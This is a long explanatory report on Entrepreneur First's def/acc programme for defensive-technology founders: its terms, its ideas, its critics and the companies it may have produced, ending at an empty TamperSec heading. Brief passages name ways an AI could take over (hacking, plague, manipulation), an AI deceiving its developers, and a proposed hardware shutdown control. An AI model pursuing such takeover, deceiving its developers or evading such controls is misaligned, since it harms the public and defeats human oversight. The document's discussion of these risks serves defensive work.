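# Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme for founders of defensive technology companies

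## How the programme worked

Def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, was a 2024 programme in London for people who wanted to start companies that protect against large technological risks, including pandemics, cyberattacks and powerful AI. Entrepreneur First (EF), an investor that funds people before they have a co-founder or an idea, ran the programme, and EF's co-founder Matt Clifford led it. He adapted the name from d/acc, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to speed up technologies that favour defence. Defensive technology here means anything that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a vaccine or software for investigating a cyberattack.

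EF had been putting strangers together to start companies for more than a decade by then. Def/acc was a themed version of its usual programme and worked mostly the same way.

### Entrepreneur First and Matt Clifford

Alice Bentinck and Clifford founded EF in London in 2011, after both had worked as consultants at McKinsey. While there, Clifford wondered what would happen if Britain's most ambitious people built products instead of becoming bankers, lawyers and consultants, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*. In *A tech accelerator grows in London*, Weinberg (2014) described technical graduates turning away from banks and large corporations to build products. EF started as a non-profit and began investing in 2015. It chooses individuals who later form teams, whereas other startup programmes mostly choose existing teams.

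In March 2026 Entrepreneurs First (EF) announced $200 million of new capital and put the combined value of its portfolio companies at more than $16 billion, up from $3 billion in 2021. That total includes shares in the companies that EF doesn't own; Clifford gives the valuation of EF's holding company as $1.3 billion. EF had paired around 500 founding teams by October 2025, according to Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First scraps France and Germany schemes in favour of US* (2025). Press coverage in 2024 still called the company Entrepreneur First, but its website used Entrepreneurs First by April 2025.

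Clifford came to def/acc from government work. He had read history at Cambridge and taken a master's in political science at MIT, as he told Clare News' *Investing in talent*. He was 25 when he co-founded EF. In 2022 he became the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. In 2023 he led the design of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, and took a sabbatical from EF to lead the preparations and negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Bentinck succeeded him as EF's chief executive in December 2023, and Clifford became chair, the role he held while running def/acc.

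### How people find a co-founder at EF

EF recruits people individually to cohorts in which everyone has agreed to start a company but most don't yet have a co-founder. In *Reflecting on my time at Entrepreneur First* (2024), a member of the April to July 2024 cohort recalled that James Richards of EF contacted them on LinkedIn and that they received an offer after a few interviews. They ignored it for a month, until anonymised profiles of people who had already accepted persuaded them to join.

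The first twelve weeks, which EF calls Form, open with a residential weekend. Participants pair off and test how productively they work together on an idea. If a pairing disappoints, they split up and try someone else. EF encourages them to do this quickly and repeatedly over the first eight weeks, so that splitting up carries no stigma. Staff called "talent investors" coach them and check on their progress weekly. EF says around 80% of participants have a co-founder and an idea within those eight weeks. The pairs spend the rest of Form building, then pitch to EF's Investment Committee, which decides whom to fund. Those it turns down keep their grant, owe nothing and give up no equity.

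The 80% figure is the share of people who paired up. EF does not give alongside it the share whose team the committee goes on to fund, which an applicant would probably want more. In *Entrepreneur First London*, a member of an earlier cohort of about 80 people recalled staff announcing at the start that most of the room would not make it to the end. The participant had about 45 one-to-one coffees in the first 15 working days. Over six weeks, the participant's idea changed from harvesting energy for small connected devices to computer vision for construction sites, and then to data on planning applications. Two pairings nearly worked. One failed because both people could build but neither wanted to sell, and the other because they liked each other but could not agree on a problem.

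The 2024 participant also worked with several co-founders, and spent most of the time on "customer development", which means interviewing potential customers to find out whether anyone needs the product. The participant found the pressure wearing and the constant criticism from staff demotivating at times, and did not receive investment. Both people still recommend the experience, and the first did it twice. Two memoirs by people who left without funding are hardly a fair sample of EF's results, but they agree with EF's description of how the programme works, and they show that participants spend much of the twelve weeks on co-founders and potential customers before turning to technology.

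Funded teams continue to a second twelve weeks, called Launch. They release a first version of their product, sign up customers or continue their research, then pitch to outside investors for a seed round at a demo day. (The seed round usually follows a pre-seed round, a startup's first outside funding, which here comes from EF.) EF held its first demo day in San Francisco in April 2024, a month before the def/acc announcement. Thirty-two companies pitched, most of them working on applied AI, according to *Entrepreneur First hosts first demo day in San Francisco after US move* (Lewin, 2024).

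### The def/acc timetable

Clifford (2024) announced the programme on 20 May in *Introducing def/acc at EF*. He wrote that he had asked himself what he could do in the private sector after the Bletchley summit to help AI turn out well, and had decided to help people build defensive companies. He invited applications from future founders and very young companies, and posed questions for them rather than listing products. He asked what would make a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well, and what governments will need against attackers with far stronger cyber capabilities. He also asked about preserving a shared sense of reality, human agency, and preventing or detecting the next pandemic.

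Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in EF, was to open the programme with Clifford at an event in London on 30 May. Clifford set an early application deadline of 12 June and a final one of 17 July, and advised people to apply early because he would fill places as he went.

EF extended its final application deadline to 2 August for people inspired by a podcast interview with Buterin about defensive acceleration. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, published the long interview that summer, and the host, Rob Wiblin, told listeners about the extension. EF's reasons for it are not on record.

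Clifford gave 2 September as the last date for joining, with help available sooner to anyone who had an offer and was ready. The programme followed EF's usual pattern. Participants received a stipend for twelve weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas, and in exchange EF got an option to invest at the end. If EF invested, the team spent another twelve weeks in London or, if it preferred, San Francisco, preparing for its seed round. With a 2 September start and no breaks, the first half would have ended in late November 2024 and the second in mid-February 2025.

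Clifford did not say how much the stipend was. EF's current grant for London participants is £6,000, or £500 a week, though the 2024 amount may have differed.

### The investment terms

Clifford offered each team that EF chose to fund $125,000 for 8% of the company, plus another $125,000 through what he called an MFN SAFE. Every EF programme offered the same terms at the time.

An investment of $125,000 for 8% values the whole company at $1,562,500 ($125,000 ÷ 0.08), including EF's money.

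The second part takes longer to explain. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) is a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company sells shares to new investors at a set price. Most SAFEs have a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the money can convert into shares. A lower cap gives the investor more shares. In the "post-money" form, which Y Combinator's *SAFE User Guide* covers, the cap is a valuation that already includes the SAFE investors' money. If the company is worth more than the cap by the time the shares are sold, the arithmetic is one division, as Mondaq gives it:

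SAFE amount ÷ valuation cap = ownership stake

Stakes from several post-money SAFEs add up and do not dilute one another. The founders bear the cost of each new one.

EF invests its second $125,000 through an MFN ("most favoured nation") SAFE, which has no cap of its own. If the company later signs a SAFE with another investor on better terms, EF's SAFE takes on those terms. For example, if the next investors get a SAFE with a post-money cap of $10 million, the same cap applies to EF's SAFE, and EF's $125,000 converts to 1.25% ($125,000 ÷ $10,000,000). Adding the fixed 8% brings EF's total to 9.25%. The table shows the same calculation for other caps. The $12.5 million row matches the worked example in Entrepreneurs First's *Illustrative cap tables*; the other two caps are also illustrative.

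| Cap in the later SAFE | Second $125,000 converts to | Total with the fixed 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| $10 million | 1.25% | 9.25% |
| $12.5 million | 1% | 9% |

New investment then dilutes all existing shareholders. In EF's example, investors put in $10 million at a valuation of $40 million before the investment, which buys them 20% of the company. This reduces a 9.25% holding to 7.4%, or slightly less if the company also sets aside more shares for employees.

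In that case, the most-favoured-nation clause quadruples the stake EF gets for its second $125,000. With the inherited $10 million cap, the money converts into 1% of the enlarged company. If the company had gone straight to the $10 million round with no SAFE in between, the money would have converted at the round's price into 0.25%.

The first $125,000 is the expensive part for founders, because EF takes 8% of the company for it. At a $10 million cap, the same sum would buy 1.25%. A team that reaches that valuation has in effect paid EF the other 6.75% for investing early and for the stipend, introductions and coaching. Whether that is a good price depends on whether the founders would have met without EF. It may well be for people who arrive alone, but it is harder to justify for a team that already exists.

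Under EF's current published terms, the second $125,000 comes from EF and a partner, Transpose Platform, so the two may split the 9.25% stake. Only teams that move to San Francisco and incorporate in Delaware can get this money. Clifford mentioned neither the partner nor these conditions in May 2024, when San Francisco was still optional. A company that incorporates in the UK now gets a convertible loan note, the local equivalent, in place of EF's own SAFE.

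### What was different about this cohort

Clifford himself was the first difference. He promised to run the programme personally and to advise every team that EF funded, work that normally falls to EF's staff and its pool of outside advisers. How much time he had for it is another question, since in July, before the programme began, the new Labour government asked him to draw up a national plan for AI. (He has since joined the AI company Anthropic.)

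He had also lined up an unusual set of speakers and advisers. Besides Hoffman, those who had agreed to get involved by May were:

- Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce
- Patrick Vallance, previously the British government's chief scientific adviser
- Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND and had worked in national security
- Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and chair
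- Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders

These people are useful contacts for a startup selling defensive technology, because the customer is often a government and a new graduate developing a pandemic sensor can't ordinarily ask someone like Kate Bingham about government procurement. But agreeing to get involved can mean anything from one evening talk to months of advice, and there is no public account of how much they did.

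EF ordinarily takes only individuals, but for def/acc Clifford was willing to consider a very small number of teams that were already building companies. These teams would go through the same programme but receive the investment at the start instead of after twelve weeks. Some def/acc companies may therefore have started before the programme, which matters when judging its results.

Microsoft became the cohort's exclusive cloud partner and offered its startups up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service, including access to the specialised chips used to train AI models. Microsoft's wording leaves it unclear whether the sum was for each startup or for all of them together. It was probably for each, since Entrepreneur First now lists $350,000 in Azure credits among its standard benefits for founders. That also means the credits were less specific to defensive technology than they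 appeared in 2024.

Microsoft called the group EF's "Autumn AI cohort", and Clifford now describes the programme as one for founders who want a future with powerful AI to go well. In May 2024 he had described a broader scope that also included pandemics, cybercrime and nuclear war. Microsoft listed James Richards as the contact for anyone wanting to join or support future cohorts, so someone at EF was evidently considering another, but there is no record of a second def/acc cohort.

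EF has not published how many people applied to the first def/acc cohort or how many took part. Clifford called it "a small EF cohort" in advance, which suggests fewer people than the 80 or so in the earlier London group. Without both figures, outsiders can't work out how selective the programme was or what share of its participants ended up with a company.

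## The case for funding defence through startups

Supporters of def/acc believe that the world builds too little defensive technology, an idea that comes from Buterin. They also believe that founders with venture capital can build more of it, which comes mostly from EF. A person can hold either belief without the other, and Buterin doubts that businesses can build all the defensive technology needed.

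### Buterin's argument for d/acc

Buterin published a long essay on techno-optimism in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He pointed out that life expectancy had risen over a century, with only small setbacks from the world wars, and he considered a decade's delay to new technology very harmful.

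But he thought direction mattered as well as speed, and that people could choose which technologies to speed up. Some technologies make people safer much more reliably than others, and some repair the damage that earlier ones did. Companies that maximise profit won't automatically pick these. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to make it recover, and solar panels improved so much because people who worried about the climate spent decades working on them and paying for research.

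Buterin wants them to choose technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. Oxford researchers had set out a similar idea in 2022 as "differential technology development". Better defences mean fewer people get hurt, and he also sees a political benefit, because they reduce the need for coercion. For example, governments have less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly, and the police have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure.

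He sorts defensive technology into four categories. Physical and bio defence protect the material world, at large and microscopic scales respectively. Cyber and info defence protect the digital world. In cyber defence, unlike info defence, reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

| Category | Typical threat | One of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical defence | War, broken supply chains | Starlink's satellite internet, which helped keep Ukraine connected |
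| Bio defence | Pandemics | Open-source vaccines that local facilities can make |
| Cyber defence | Hacking, theft of digital money | Security chips that stay safe when a hacker breaks into the rest of the phone |
| Info defence | Misinformation, some scams | Community Notes, which adds context to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve it |

Part of the essay addresses people who build things for a living. Buterin thought the AI safety movement's main message to developers was to stop. Under d/acc, they can keep building profitable products but should choose them much more carefully. EF made founders a similar offer six months later.

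### What Buterin added in 2025

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin answered the objection he had found most compelling. Some people in AI safety expected AI to match humans within about three years and to far surpass them three years after that. They argued that this left no time to build all these defences, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work.

Buterin's first answer was legal liability for harm done with AI. He would hold users liable first, then the companies that offer AI as a service and those that develop it. He also suggested holding the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over that equipment to do catastrophic harm. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. In one design, a chip in industrial AI hardware would shut the hardware down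 unless three international bodies signed a new approval every week.

He regards both measures as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. They would give people more time to build defences against the main ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or manipulating people. Liability would also help startups directly, because a company that has to pay for the damage an AI does through its hacked servers has a good reason to buy better security.

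The 2025 essay also connects technologies that help people "survive" with those that help them "thrive". Solar panels and batteries provide clean growth and make a region less dependent on distant suppliers. Small, cheap medical scanners could help treat disease and connect brains to computers. This ought to interest founders, who would struggle to live off a product that people need only in a catastrophe but can earn money in the meantime from one that also has an everyday use.

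Buterin is less encouraging about business as a whole, conceding that d/acc's aim of avoiding central points of control frustrates many traditional business models. Some recipients of grants from Balvi, a fund for defences against airborne disease, have built successful companies on open-source work. But he thinks other important projects will need continuing support, and he has spent years designing ways to fund public goods, which benefit very large groups but have no obvious business model.

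### Who pays for safety?

When Clifford announced def/acc, he recommended Buterin's 2023 essay and another by Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute. He didn't give the title of Nielsen's essay, but judging by its subject and date, it is probably *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), which came out two days after Buterin's.

Nielsen admired the essay but thought it left open the central economic question of how to change the market so that safety is more profitable. Safety is often a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they have paid, so whoever supplies it can't collect its full value, and the market supplies too little. Nielsen's example is the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He had no answer to the question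 himself, and he did not think an appeal to developers' values would be enough.

This is a good reason to fund defence on purpose, but also a reason to expect that defence will be hard to sell, though probably more so for some products than for others. A bank that buys security software gets much of the benefit itself and will pay accordingly. A city that detects an outbreak early mostly protects people who live elsewhere, so it will tend to spend less on detection than detection is worth. If so, venture capital suits cyber defence better than pandemic detection, unless governments become customers.

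Nielsen had a deeper worry about what he calls recipes for ruin, which are technologies that could threaten civilisation and are trivial to make once someone knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but only a good start if some do, because the only workable protection may be for nobody to learn them.

### Clifford's version

Clifford believes that almost everything people value depends on scientific and technological progress, which sometimes creates dangerous capabilities. He said society can then "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating the technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. As an example, he said Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages if the world had better missile defence.

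He claimed that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch", whatever one thinks of regulation or popular movements, though he did not claim that technology alone would be enough. The free-lunch argument is the most persuasive part of his case. A ban needs wide agreement, and it sacrifices real benefits if the danger turns out to be small. A better vaccine is worth having either way, and a few people can start work on one before any government has decided what to do.

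The phrase "free lunch" fits some defences better than others. Early warning of a pandemic threatens nobody, but a country that sees its rival build missile defences may respond by building more missiles, which makes missile defence an odd example to choose.

Clifford also quoted Buterin's 2023 essay, but he ended the quotation partway through a sentence. He kept the point that choosing the right directions takes human intention and left out Buterin's reason, that maximising profit will not automatically lead to them. He may only have wanted a shorter quotation, but a startup investor still has to address the reason he left out.

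Three of Clifford's five questions for founders match Buterin's categories. Pandemics fall under bio defence, stronger hackers under cyber defence, and a shared sense of reality under info defence, for which Clifford suggested "Community notes for everything". The other two, on human agency and a world full of AI agents, are close to Buterin's fear that people could become the pets of superintelligent machines. None of the five covers missile defence or any other physical protection, although Clifford's definition of def/acc mentions nuclear war.

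### How def/acc differs from d/acc

Unlike the "def" in def/acc, the "d" in Buterin's d/acc also stands for decentralised and democratic. He wants protection that works without assuming that the good guys are in charge. In the 2025 essay he explicitly rejects defence that ignores this condition, because the central authority is often a source of danger itself. He cites Covid-19, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne. He also considers militaries the most likely to be responsible if superintelligent AI ends in disaster.

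Clifford set no such condition. He wanted founders to build tools for governments, and missile defence is almost by definition a job for the state. Software that helps a security agency watch networks for terrorists could count as def/acc but fail Buterin's test, particularly if the agency could use it against the public.

Buterin offered some evidence that people share his distrust of central power. He ran nine polls on social media, and in every one a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. But Nielsen pointed out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike centralised solutions already.

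Dropping the condition has a practical advantage for an investor, because governments are natural customers for pandemic detection and national security, where private buyers have the least reason to pay. But it also leaves Clifford's version with no built-in protection against a government that misuses what it buys.

### Why use a company?

Two EF interns made the case for startups more explicitly than Clifford had. Prince and Josh, who give only their first names, argued in 2025 that for-profit companies are an underused way to make AI safer. They summed up their reasoning in a formula:

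impact = magnitude × direction

The interns wrote that most people in AI safety concentrate on direction, meaning whether their work helps at all, and neglect magnitude, meaning how much the work changes. They did not put numbers on either, but invented ones show how the formula works. Suppose direction runs from −1 for purely harmful work to +1 for purely helpful work. A research project with a magnitude of 1 and a direction of 0.9 has an impact of 0.9. A company with a magnitude of 20 has a larger impact with a direction of only 0.05, because 20 × 0.05 = 1. If its direction is −0.05, however, its impact is −1, and it does more harm than the research project does good. A small error in direction therefore matters more for a larger company.

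Prince and Josh expect startups to have the larger magnitude because promising ones can raise money from investors who expect a return. Charities can grow only as far as donations allow, and donors have far less to spend than these investors. A startup that raises money can hire quickly, which matters to the interns because they think existing AI safety organisations can't expand fast enough to employ all the talented people who want to work in the field. They also think many of those people would make good founders because they are ambitious, technically skilled and curious enough to have found an unusual field.

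Supporters could add that venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few very large successes. Def/acc would likewise not need most of its companies to survive, because one that made hospitals much harder to hack could justify a whole cohort.

The interns admit that it is hard to keep a growing company true to its purpose, since it has to keep hiring people who share that purpose and the pursuit of profit may change its direction. They take confidence from existing safety startups, including Goodfire, Lakera and Workshop Labs, and from the organisations looking to fund more. These examples show that founders can start such companies and raise money for them, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies reduce risk. The interns were also hardly neutral, since they worked for a startup investor and Workshop Labs had sponsored their hackathon.

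### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cybersecurity provides a recent test of the premise that attackers are gaining an advantage. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026). Software makers were already releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

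By late November the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with victims in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining cheap AI models with hacking software originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. These systems work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

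That supports the premise, but the NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't do without them. It said that good ordinary practice can prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin also reported that the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

These attacks succeeded mostly because too few people applied known defences. Many of the victims could have protected themselves by following the NCSC's free advice, and a new kind of defence would have made less difference. A startup can help by automating dull work, such as finding a forgotten access key before an attacker does.

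AI also helps with the tedious work of finding and fixing software flaws. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said it was enabling people to do this faster than ever, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He said the developers of Linux's core software had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But Chismon did not consider autonomous AI defences mature enough to rely on, which leaves room for founders to develop better ones.

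The need for defensive startups may be growing. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers had not planted a flaw in it. Ordinary good practice might be less effective against attackers with that ability than it was against the autumn's attacks. The NCSC still advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Many would struggle to work that fast by hand and might well pay a startup to do it.

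## Doubts about whether such companies reduce serious risks

A company can grow by selling a defensive product without making a catastrophe less likely. Whether it reduces the risk depends on what it sells, who else can use the product and what its founders would otherwise have done.

### A broad theme

Chris Leong edits LessWrong's *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, an online guide for people who want to found AI safety organisations. Its entry on def/acc predicts a wide variety of startups. Some might reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or never recovers from a disaster. Others might make autonomous weapons or diagnostic medical software, which generally wouldn't raise that risk but might not lower it. The criticism is mild, since the guide also gives def/acc as a reason for recommending EF to founders.

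But Clifford never limited def/acc to existential risk. He listed cybercrime among the threats, so a company that protects hospitals from ransomware serves def/acc's aims. Diagnostic software fits less well, unless it helps to detect outbreaks. EF was already funding diagnostic companies, and in the def/acc announcement Clifford said he was proud of its investment in AI for cancer screening.

Leong and Clifford disagree mostly about the goal. Leong's standard suits a donor who wants to prevent extinction, while Clifford's suits someone who wants fewer people to suffer from cybercrime. But Clifford now says the programme is about a good future with powerful AI, and a company that makes ordinary diagnostic software would need to explain why it belongs in a programme with that aim.

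A broad theme also makes it easy to relabel existing work. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, about 10% of the response is changed behaviour and 90% is new descriptions of what they were already doing. He thought good ideas had to be enforced by people who cared more about the goal than the profit, though he said this was true of any ideology. Clifford could have enforced the theme when he chose participants, but his announcement gave no test for which ideas counted as defensive.

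### Missile defence and autonomous weapons

Leong's guide may be too favourable to autonomous weapons, which can be used for attack as well as defence. According to *Swords and Shields*, their overall effect depends on which applications matter most. Some autonomous missiles search for the radars that air defences rely on, and militaries are developing drone swarms to overwhelm those defences.

Buterin is also wary of military technology, because he doesn't trust any plan that relies on one side staying both good and dominant. He said someone may start building such technology to help Ukraine, and a year later a completely different war is happening in Gaza.

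Missile defence, Clifford's example of a "free lunch", looks safer until a rival responds with more missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, discuss a simple model of missiles fired at a warship that makes the problem clear:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles, and D is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides equally among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it targets, and Q is the chance that a missile hits its target if it isn't intercepted. The table uses invented values, with P at 50% and Q at 100%.

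| Attacking missiles | Interceptors | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 5 |

The defender buys 20 interceptors, which cuts the expected hits from 10 to 2.5. The attacker then adds 10 missiles, which brings the expected hits back to 10. If the defender doubles its interceptors to 40, it can still expect 5 hits, twice as many as before the attacker responded. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could avoid this by filling the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

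The model doesn't show that a rival would respond, and Garfinkel and Dafoe take no position on whether an advantage for attackers causes arms races. But Clifford's happy ending to Jacobsen's book about nuclear war depends on a nearly perfect shield, because even 2.5 nuclear hits would be catastrophic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that past attempts to build an impermeable defence against weapons of mass destruction failed despite heavy spending.

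Partial improvements in defence might even make matters worse. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a large advantage and worst when offence had a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack then took expensive arsenals. A very large offensive advantage made war likely, but the wars were smaller and quicker. In the model, if offence starts far ahead, improving defence could leave both states worse off until defence has improved a great deal. The result has little bearing on viruses or criminals, because they aren't states deciding how much to spend on arms.

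Air filters fit Buterin's idea of defence better than interceptors do. He imagined a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others on average, and thought filters and ultraviolet light indoors could cut that to nine or fewer. Filters don't threaten other countries, so they give no country a reason to develop a more infectious virus in response.

### Tools that find software flaws

A program that finds flaws in software can help developers fix them and hackers exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites such tools as an example of defensive work that may help attackers, and includes investors among those who have to weigh the net effect.

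Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled this case too. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. The early advantage shrinks if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

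Buterin expects software to reach the later stage. If everyone had a perfect bug finder, every developer would run it before releasing any code, and attackers would have nothing left to find. When he said this in 2024, he thought it was very far away.

His argument works best for new software from a competent developer. In other software, a flaw can remain unfixed for years after it is found. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes critical infrastructure that runs unpatched software for years or even decades, because the system can't stop for an update or the developer has gone out of business. Large technology firms can pay for the best defences, and their customers get some of the benefit. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many of those customers also run software of their own, which they have to protect themselves.

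A startup that helps a water company install software fixes is therefore more likely to reduce serious risks than one that sells a tool for finding software flaws to anyone who can pay. The second startup could still do good if it gave its findings to software developers before anyone else. Founders don't have to settle whether attackers or defenders are ahead overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) calls that question less useful than how to push the balance further towards defence, which a founder can ask about a single product.

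A flaw finder is therefore close to a free lunch only if defenders get it first and can make repairs quickly.

### Pressure from customers and investors

A founder who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic still needs customers who will pay this year, and the need for revenue can draw a company away from its original purpose. *The case for AGI safety products*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this "getting pulled sideways". For example, a company might start by selling AI developers tests for dangerous behaviour. The same developers also want capability tests and simulated training environments, which are more profitable, so the company ends up helping to build more powerful AI. Its founders can justify each step by saying that the extra revenue pays for safety work, and sometimes they will be right. The Apollo member, whose own organisation was becoming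 a for-profit company, admitted to worrying about this kind of motivated reasoning.

EF's method probably adds to the pull. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford said that most startups that fail early do so because customers won't pay for what the founders consider valuable. He therefore tells founders to talk to customers as much as possible. This is sensible business advice, but it gives founders a reason to stop working on any danger that customers ignore. The earlier EF participant whose idea changed from harvesting energy to planning data in six weeks was doing what EF encourages.

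EF also looks for people with an "edge", by which Clifford means a personal competitive advantage. For someone from AI safety, that edge may be that they expected powerful AI before most investors did. A commenter on Thibodeau's *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* (2025) thought this foresight was why such people so often end up working on the most dangerous technology once they pursue profit.

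Investors also put pressure on companies. In *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, the research organisation Apart advised founders to take investment late so that they keep control. In def/acc, EF instead took its 8% at the start and then helped the team to raise more. An 8% shareholder can't usually force a company to change direction, but several rounds of investors who expect large returns might.

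The best reply is that skills carry over from ordinary problems to severe ones. A company that stops business chatbots from leaking private data may learn to monitor an AI that is deceiving its developers. Controls that stop dishonest employees from reaching sensitive systems can also restrain a misbehaving AI. Ordinary customers provide revenue and far more examples of failure than a researcher could collect by waiting for rare disasters.

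Landes and Mawby (2026), in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, went further and argued that drift is often good for a company whose original plan was bad. Founders can tell from revenue whether anyone wants their work, whereas researchers on grants can spend years on the wrong problem. Researchers also have bad incentives, such as pleasing grantmakers. Landes and Mawby have a stake in this, since Landes works for BlueDot, which trains founders, and Mawby is building an AI safety company.

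A commenter on their post said that AI safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse. The reply called Anthropic the strongest example, saying it had started as a safety company and was now clearly speeding up AI, but added that there were too few cases to call it a pattern, although nobody in the exchange had counted them.

The disagreement is mainly about how much the products these companies sell today would also reduce serious risks, and the answer varies by field. Thibodeau found it hard to think of markets outside cybersecurity and AI testing that were both large enough for a startup and important for AI safety. Cyber defence products are probably the most likely to help, because a far more capable AI would exploit many of the same weaknesses as a bank's ordinary attackers. It is less clear whether other companies' current products would still work against an engineered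 virus, or against an AI that was trying to evade them.

The Apollo writer also suggested paying people for six months to find out whether their research suits a company. The money would then become an investment or, if a non-profit made more sense, a donation. The writer described EF's def/acc as almost like this, but EF offered only the investment, so a participant whose best idea suited a non-profit would have had to look elsewhere for money.

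### Would the companies exist without EF?

Clifford told McKinsey that EF's mission is to "make companies happen that otherwise wouldn't exist". He said most startup investors behave as if the supply of founders were fixed, while EF removes the obstacles that stop talented people from becoming founders. This claim about EF's counterfactual impact is plausible for someone with a month's savings and no co-founder.

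Some teams were already building companies when they joined def/acc. Entrepreneur First (EF) may have helped those companies grow faster or survive, but it didn't create them. EF now also invites applications from people who have an early idea or are trying out a co-founder, and some of them would presumably have started a company anyway.

Able founders have other options too. LessWrong lists more than a dozen programmes and funds for AI safety founders, and Andon Labs has written about building an AI safety startup at Y Combinator. Seldon Lab offers investments of up to $500,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Some of these options may not have existed in the summer of 2024, so def/acc's applicants probably had fewer to choose from.

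Landes and Mawby argue that founders matter more than this suggests, because obvious gaps in a market can last for years. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but in 2010 Stripe's founders could still enter the market with a payment service that was easy for developers to use. If powerful AI is coming soon, getting a defensive product six months earlier might be worth a lot.

Entrepreneur First (EF) also holds that it matters who starts a company, not only which companies get started. On that view, def/acc could have done good even if someone else would have built a similar product, because a founder who worries about catastrophe may build a better one than a founder who only wants to make money. The argument is reasonable but harder to test than the claim that EF creates more companies.

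EF's public evidence doesn't test either claim. EF cites the $16 billion value of its portfolio and a founder, Barney Hussey-Yeo of Cleo, who credits it with putting him on a different trajectory. He may well be right, but nobody can observe how he would have done otherwise. EF also selects people who have consistently outperformed their peers, so they would probably have done better than average without its help.

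A fair test would compare the people EF narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Suppose that three years later 10 of 20 accepted applicants had founded a defensive company, and so had 6 of 20 rejected ones. This would suggest that the programme added about four of the ten companies, though with groups this small the difference could easily be luck. Pooling many of EF's ordinary cohorts would give a more reliable answer, but it would show only whether EF creates companies in general, not whether def/acc created defensive ones.

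EF would need to analyse the existing teams separately to see whether they grew faster than similar teams it turned away. It would also need to know what the rejected applicants did instead. Landes and Mawby's case assumes that startups bring new people into AI safety rather than just taking them from non-profits. If a founder would otherwise have spent those three years on valuable safety research, losing that research counts against the programme.

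## The companies and what is known of their results

Any such test would need a list of the companies that def/acc produced, and EF has never published one. Prince and Josh wrote that the cohort created companies building defensive technology, but named none. TamperSec, which makes protective enclosures for AI hardware, is the only company known to have named def/acc as a supporter. Four other EF companies are about the right age and kind: Asymmetric Security, Mutable Tactics, HelmGuard AI and Parakeet Security. Some may well have come from the cohort, but no public statement connects them with it.

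### TamperSec

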